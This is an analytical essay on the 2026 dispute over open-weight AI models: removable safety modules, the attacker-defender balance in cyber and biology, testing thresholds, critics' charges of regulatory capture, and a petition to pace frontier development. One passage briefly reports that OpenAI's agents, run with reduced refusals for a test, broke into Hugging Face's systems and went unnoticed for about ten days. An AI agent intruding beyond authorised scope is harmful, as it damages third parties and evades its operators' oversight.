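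Their main aim was to let one company serve different versions of a model to different customers, depending on how much it trusted them. A developer publishing weights could do the same by leaving the sensitive modules out of the file. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes this for models that, like Amazon's Ergo, use only some of their parts at a time. The developer adds new parts, trains them on the dangerous material while the original parts learn to work without it, and removes the new parts before release.

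No one has shown that any of this works on a model the size of K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Hacking may also be harder to separate out than virology, since finding flaws in software overlaps with the ordinary programming that customers pay for. Anthropic describes its own results as preliminary, has not used the method in any of its production models, and is not sure it ever will.

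The research gives some support to both sides. *Deep Ignorance* released its models, so others can attack the safeguards and try to improve them, much as the letter's signatories hoped. But safeguards survive publication only if they are in the weights before release. A closed developer can use the same methods and also add a filter later, when somebody discovers a problem. Amodei's objection to "necessarily" is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that open models can't have useful safeguards.

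### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

There is some reason to expect attackers to gain first in computer security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover everything. An attacker can also reuse the same code on many victims.

How long open models take to match closed ones matters a great deal here. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was finding a lag of only a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder.

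Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and an open model can do it in May. Software companies with access to the closed model have four months to find and fix their flaws before everyone else can look for them. That is plenty of time for a browser maker, since most users install its updates within weeks. A water company that updates its control equipment once a year will still be exposed in May, whichever model it uses. A delay before open release therefore mostly helps defenders who can act quickly.

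It also helps only the defenders to whom the developer gives access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. Hugging Face had no such access when OpenAI's agents broke in, and the closed tools it tried refused to help. Mishcon de Reya points out that OpenAI had reduced its model's refusals for a test, so the attacking system was less restricted than the tools available to Hugging Face. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the break-in, and OpenAI took around ten days to notice it.

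The same analysis describes authorised work that commercial models regularly refuse, such as reproducing an attack on a system the tester has permission to examine. Open models are currently the only reliable option for this work. These cases support the signatories' claim that defenders need open models, though vetted access to a less restricted closed model would meet much of that need.

Amodei's example comes from biology, where he expects a strong advantage for attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus that could cause a pandemic into a weapon, using widely available materials. The virus would then spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker. Defenders would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and get it to millions of people. He thinks this would take years even in the best case, and cites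 Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Giving every hospital the same model would help with the research, but defenders would still have to build factories and vaccinate people.

The argument that the defence would be slow is convincing, but it is less certain how much a model helps the attacker. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of showing that the model could do so. Anyone attempting an attack would also need materials and laboratory skill.

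Defenders can work on those other steps. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and that governments stockpile protective masks and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. These measures would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none, but most take years. Until they are in place, the risk of biological attacks is the best reason to withhold the weights of some models.

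### Could mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Amodei had asked for binding tests before K3 appeared. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, compared frontier models to airliners and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe one. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so the government could stop an unsafe open model only by blocking its release.

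In the framework it released alongside the essay, Anthropic suggests that an agency could act when tests show that a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards active. Possible penalties include fines, a halt to further releases until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. Anthropic offered these as options and left much of the design to policymakers.

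The framework never mentions open weights, but it would affect them heavily because it takes active safeguards into account. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests, and the rules permit at most 10 useful answers. Without safeguards, the model gives 600. A closed developer adds a filter that stops 99% of these, so 6 get through and the model passes. If another developer wants to publish the same weights, the testers must assume that attackers will leave the filter out, so the model fails with 600.

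A rule that treats both developers alike would therefore ban one of them from releasing its model. This fits Amodei's position, since he opposes a ban on open models "as a category" and the test would stop only the dangerous ones. But OpenAI's Astra already counts as critically dangerous in cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules. If all frontier models soon have abilities like Astra's, the test would in practice keep every frontier model closed. Removable modules could prevent that, so it is important to Amodei's case that they work in full-size models.

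The framework would not cover most open models. It applies to a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would pass the calculation threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, a large but realistic amount. Meta easily meets the spending condition. IBM's small Granite models would fall far below the calculation threshold.

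The framework might have missed K3. Moonshot's adviser put the company's revenue at more than $200 million a year. If it was below $500 million, the rules would have covered Moonshot only if it spent over $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic did foresee that a threshold based on abilities might one day make sense, and Amodei's phrase in July, "sufficiently capable", would fit K3 better than the revenue and spending thresholds.

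An American agency couldn't stop a company in Beijing from releasing a model's weights. It could forbid American businesses to use the model, but Amodei argued that such bans do nothing about attackers. A purely American testing requirement would mainly affect companies such as Meta and Amazon, while an equally dangerous Chinese model stayed available to anyone who ignored the rules. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. At least for open models, his proposal depends heavily on such cooperation.

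Techdirt (2026) raised a separate worry about cost, arguing that compulsory testing can become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. The exemption for smaller developers addresses much of this worry. Mishcon de Reya called it the right structure, but added that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. A test can have that effect even if it isn't designed to penalise openness, as the filter example shows.

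### Sacks, Gurley and Lee

David Sacks, the White House's outside adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules only a company like itself could easily meet. "They won't stop until they kneecap open source," he wrote on X (quoted in The Next Web). Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August he again accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win regulation that would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors.

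Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark wrote in another post, quoted by The Next Web, that he thought Anthropic was reluctant because downloadable models threaten the way it makes money. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, which develops open models, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were far more interesting than those that signed, and tagged Claude in the post. Lee's company also stood to gain from open models.

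Gurley was right that Anthropic had a commercial interest. The company sells access to closed models at premium prices, and it was preparing to go public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios. Investors would pay less for its shares if they expected free models to force its prices down. But OpenAI had the same kind of business, was also preparing to go public, and signed. The commercial motive explains why Anthropic might have disliked the letter, but not why it was the only one of the three that didn't sign.

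Amodei's views also predate the dispute. He had set out both fears in *The Adolescence of Technology* six months earlier and asked for binding tests five weeks before K3 came out, so he didn't invent a safety argument in July to fend off Moonshot. Commercial interest may still have played a part, because Anthropic was selling closed models all along.

Amodei publicly called a ban on Chinese models useless while the government was still considering one. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have had good reason to welcome the ban, or at least to keep quiet. He also supported rules that would bind Anthropic, including the stricter version of the Massachusetts bill. Sacks could answer that an incumbent seeking regulatory capture would support such rules too, since it can afford the tests. That makes the charge hard to refute, but it also makes support for regulation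 weak evidence for it.

Fortune replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei's comparison with airliners is not entirely reassuring, because two companies make most of the world's large airliners. That is largely because airliners cost so much to design, and the cost of training frontier models may similarly limit the number of developers, with or without tests.

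The critics make a stronger case about distillation. Techdirt argued that if tests catch dangerous models however their developers made them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This leaves out Amodei's main fear, a model built in secret for the Chinese army. Such a model would never go through a public test, so slowing its development is a separate aim. Amodei thought distillation could bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. But a crackdown is also the measure that would most directly protect Anthropic's income. Mishcon de Reya judged that the concern about China may be right as American policy but is not a safety argument.

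Anthropic's complaint about distillation is also awkward because the company itself used other people's work without permission. Axios pointed out that it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a reason to doubt its moral authority, but it has little bearing on whether distillation speeds up Chinese military AI.

### The comparison with Anthropic's June protest

In the article that quoted Sacks, Gurley and Lee, The Next Web argued that Anthropic had already made the letter's case in June, when the government's order took Fable and Mythos off the market. Anthropic had protested that other companies' models had the same ability and that the precedent could stop all new frontier releases. According to The Next Web, the letter uses the same reasoning, that restricting a capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules and leaves the ability available elsewhere.

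About 100 security specialists had supported Anthropic at the time, writing in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Fable became unavailable and cited the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models, a sales pitch close to the open-weight letter's argument about control. Zhipu's shares rose 33%.

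The article, published on 27 July, criticised Anthropic for its silence, but Amodei issued a statement within hours. Like the signatories, he opposed a ban, and he made the same argument The Next Web had found in the letter, that a ban would restrict legitimate businesses but not attackers.

They differ over publishing the strongest models, and the comparison with June is weaker on this point. The Next Web itself gave the likely reply, that Anthropic had wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and had never asked to give the weights away. If Fable had proved dangerous after its return, Anthropic could have switched it off again.

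A better reason to think Anthropic was consistent is that two days before the order, Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases, but only with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The framework would hold models of equal ability to the same standard and let developers challenge a decision in court. The June order singled out one company and gave little explanation, so Anthropic could reasonably object to it and still want tests. The security specialists took a similar view. They did not all favour regulation, but they asked that any rules be based on scientific evaluation, come from a democratic process, and give developers time to fix problems.

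### "Pacing the Frontier"

The day after his statement, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' petition to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that it began with 1,134 signatories. They included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed.

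The petition asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* described it as a call to slow the release of the most advanced models. The article also noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had not signed, though he said in an interview that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

The signers see a problem that no company can solve alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared it to the prisoner's dilemma. If two labs both slow down, each has more time to make its models safe and neither falls behind. If only one does, it loses customers and researchers to the other, which builds the dangerous model anyway. Neither lab therefore slows down unless it can check that the other has too.

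Anthropic had already written in early June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

People from OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the petition days after their employers had signed the open-weight letter, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the two. In practice there is some tension, because if the leading labs agreed to pause, anyone with enough computing power could continue research with models whose weights were already public. An agreement would be easier to keep if governments knew who had large numbers of advanced chips. Tracking chips fits Amodei's emphasis on them, and would matter much less for the small open models that he called a public good.

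### Anthropic's position by December

By late November, Amodei's statement had only one recorded edit. On 28 July, Anthropic added that the research on modular training was a collaboration with AE Studio. Anthropic had released no open-weight model before the letter, and it appears to have released none between then and early December. Its newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, are closed.

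The company also kept asking for stricter rules than its competitors wanted. Its support for the Massachusetts bill had openly divided it from other developers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the July petition. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work.

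The federal government moved closer to Amodei's position on chips with its November rule on overseas data centres. It did not adopt his testing proposal, since the White House plan was voluntary and left out open models.
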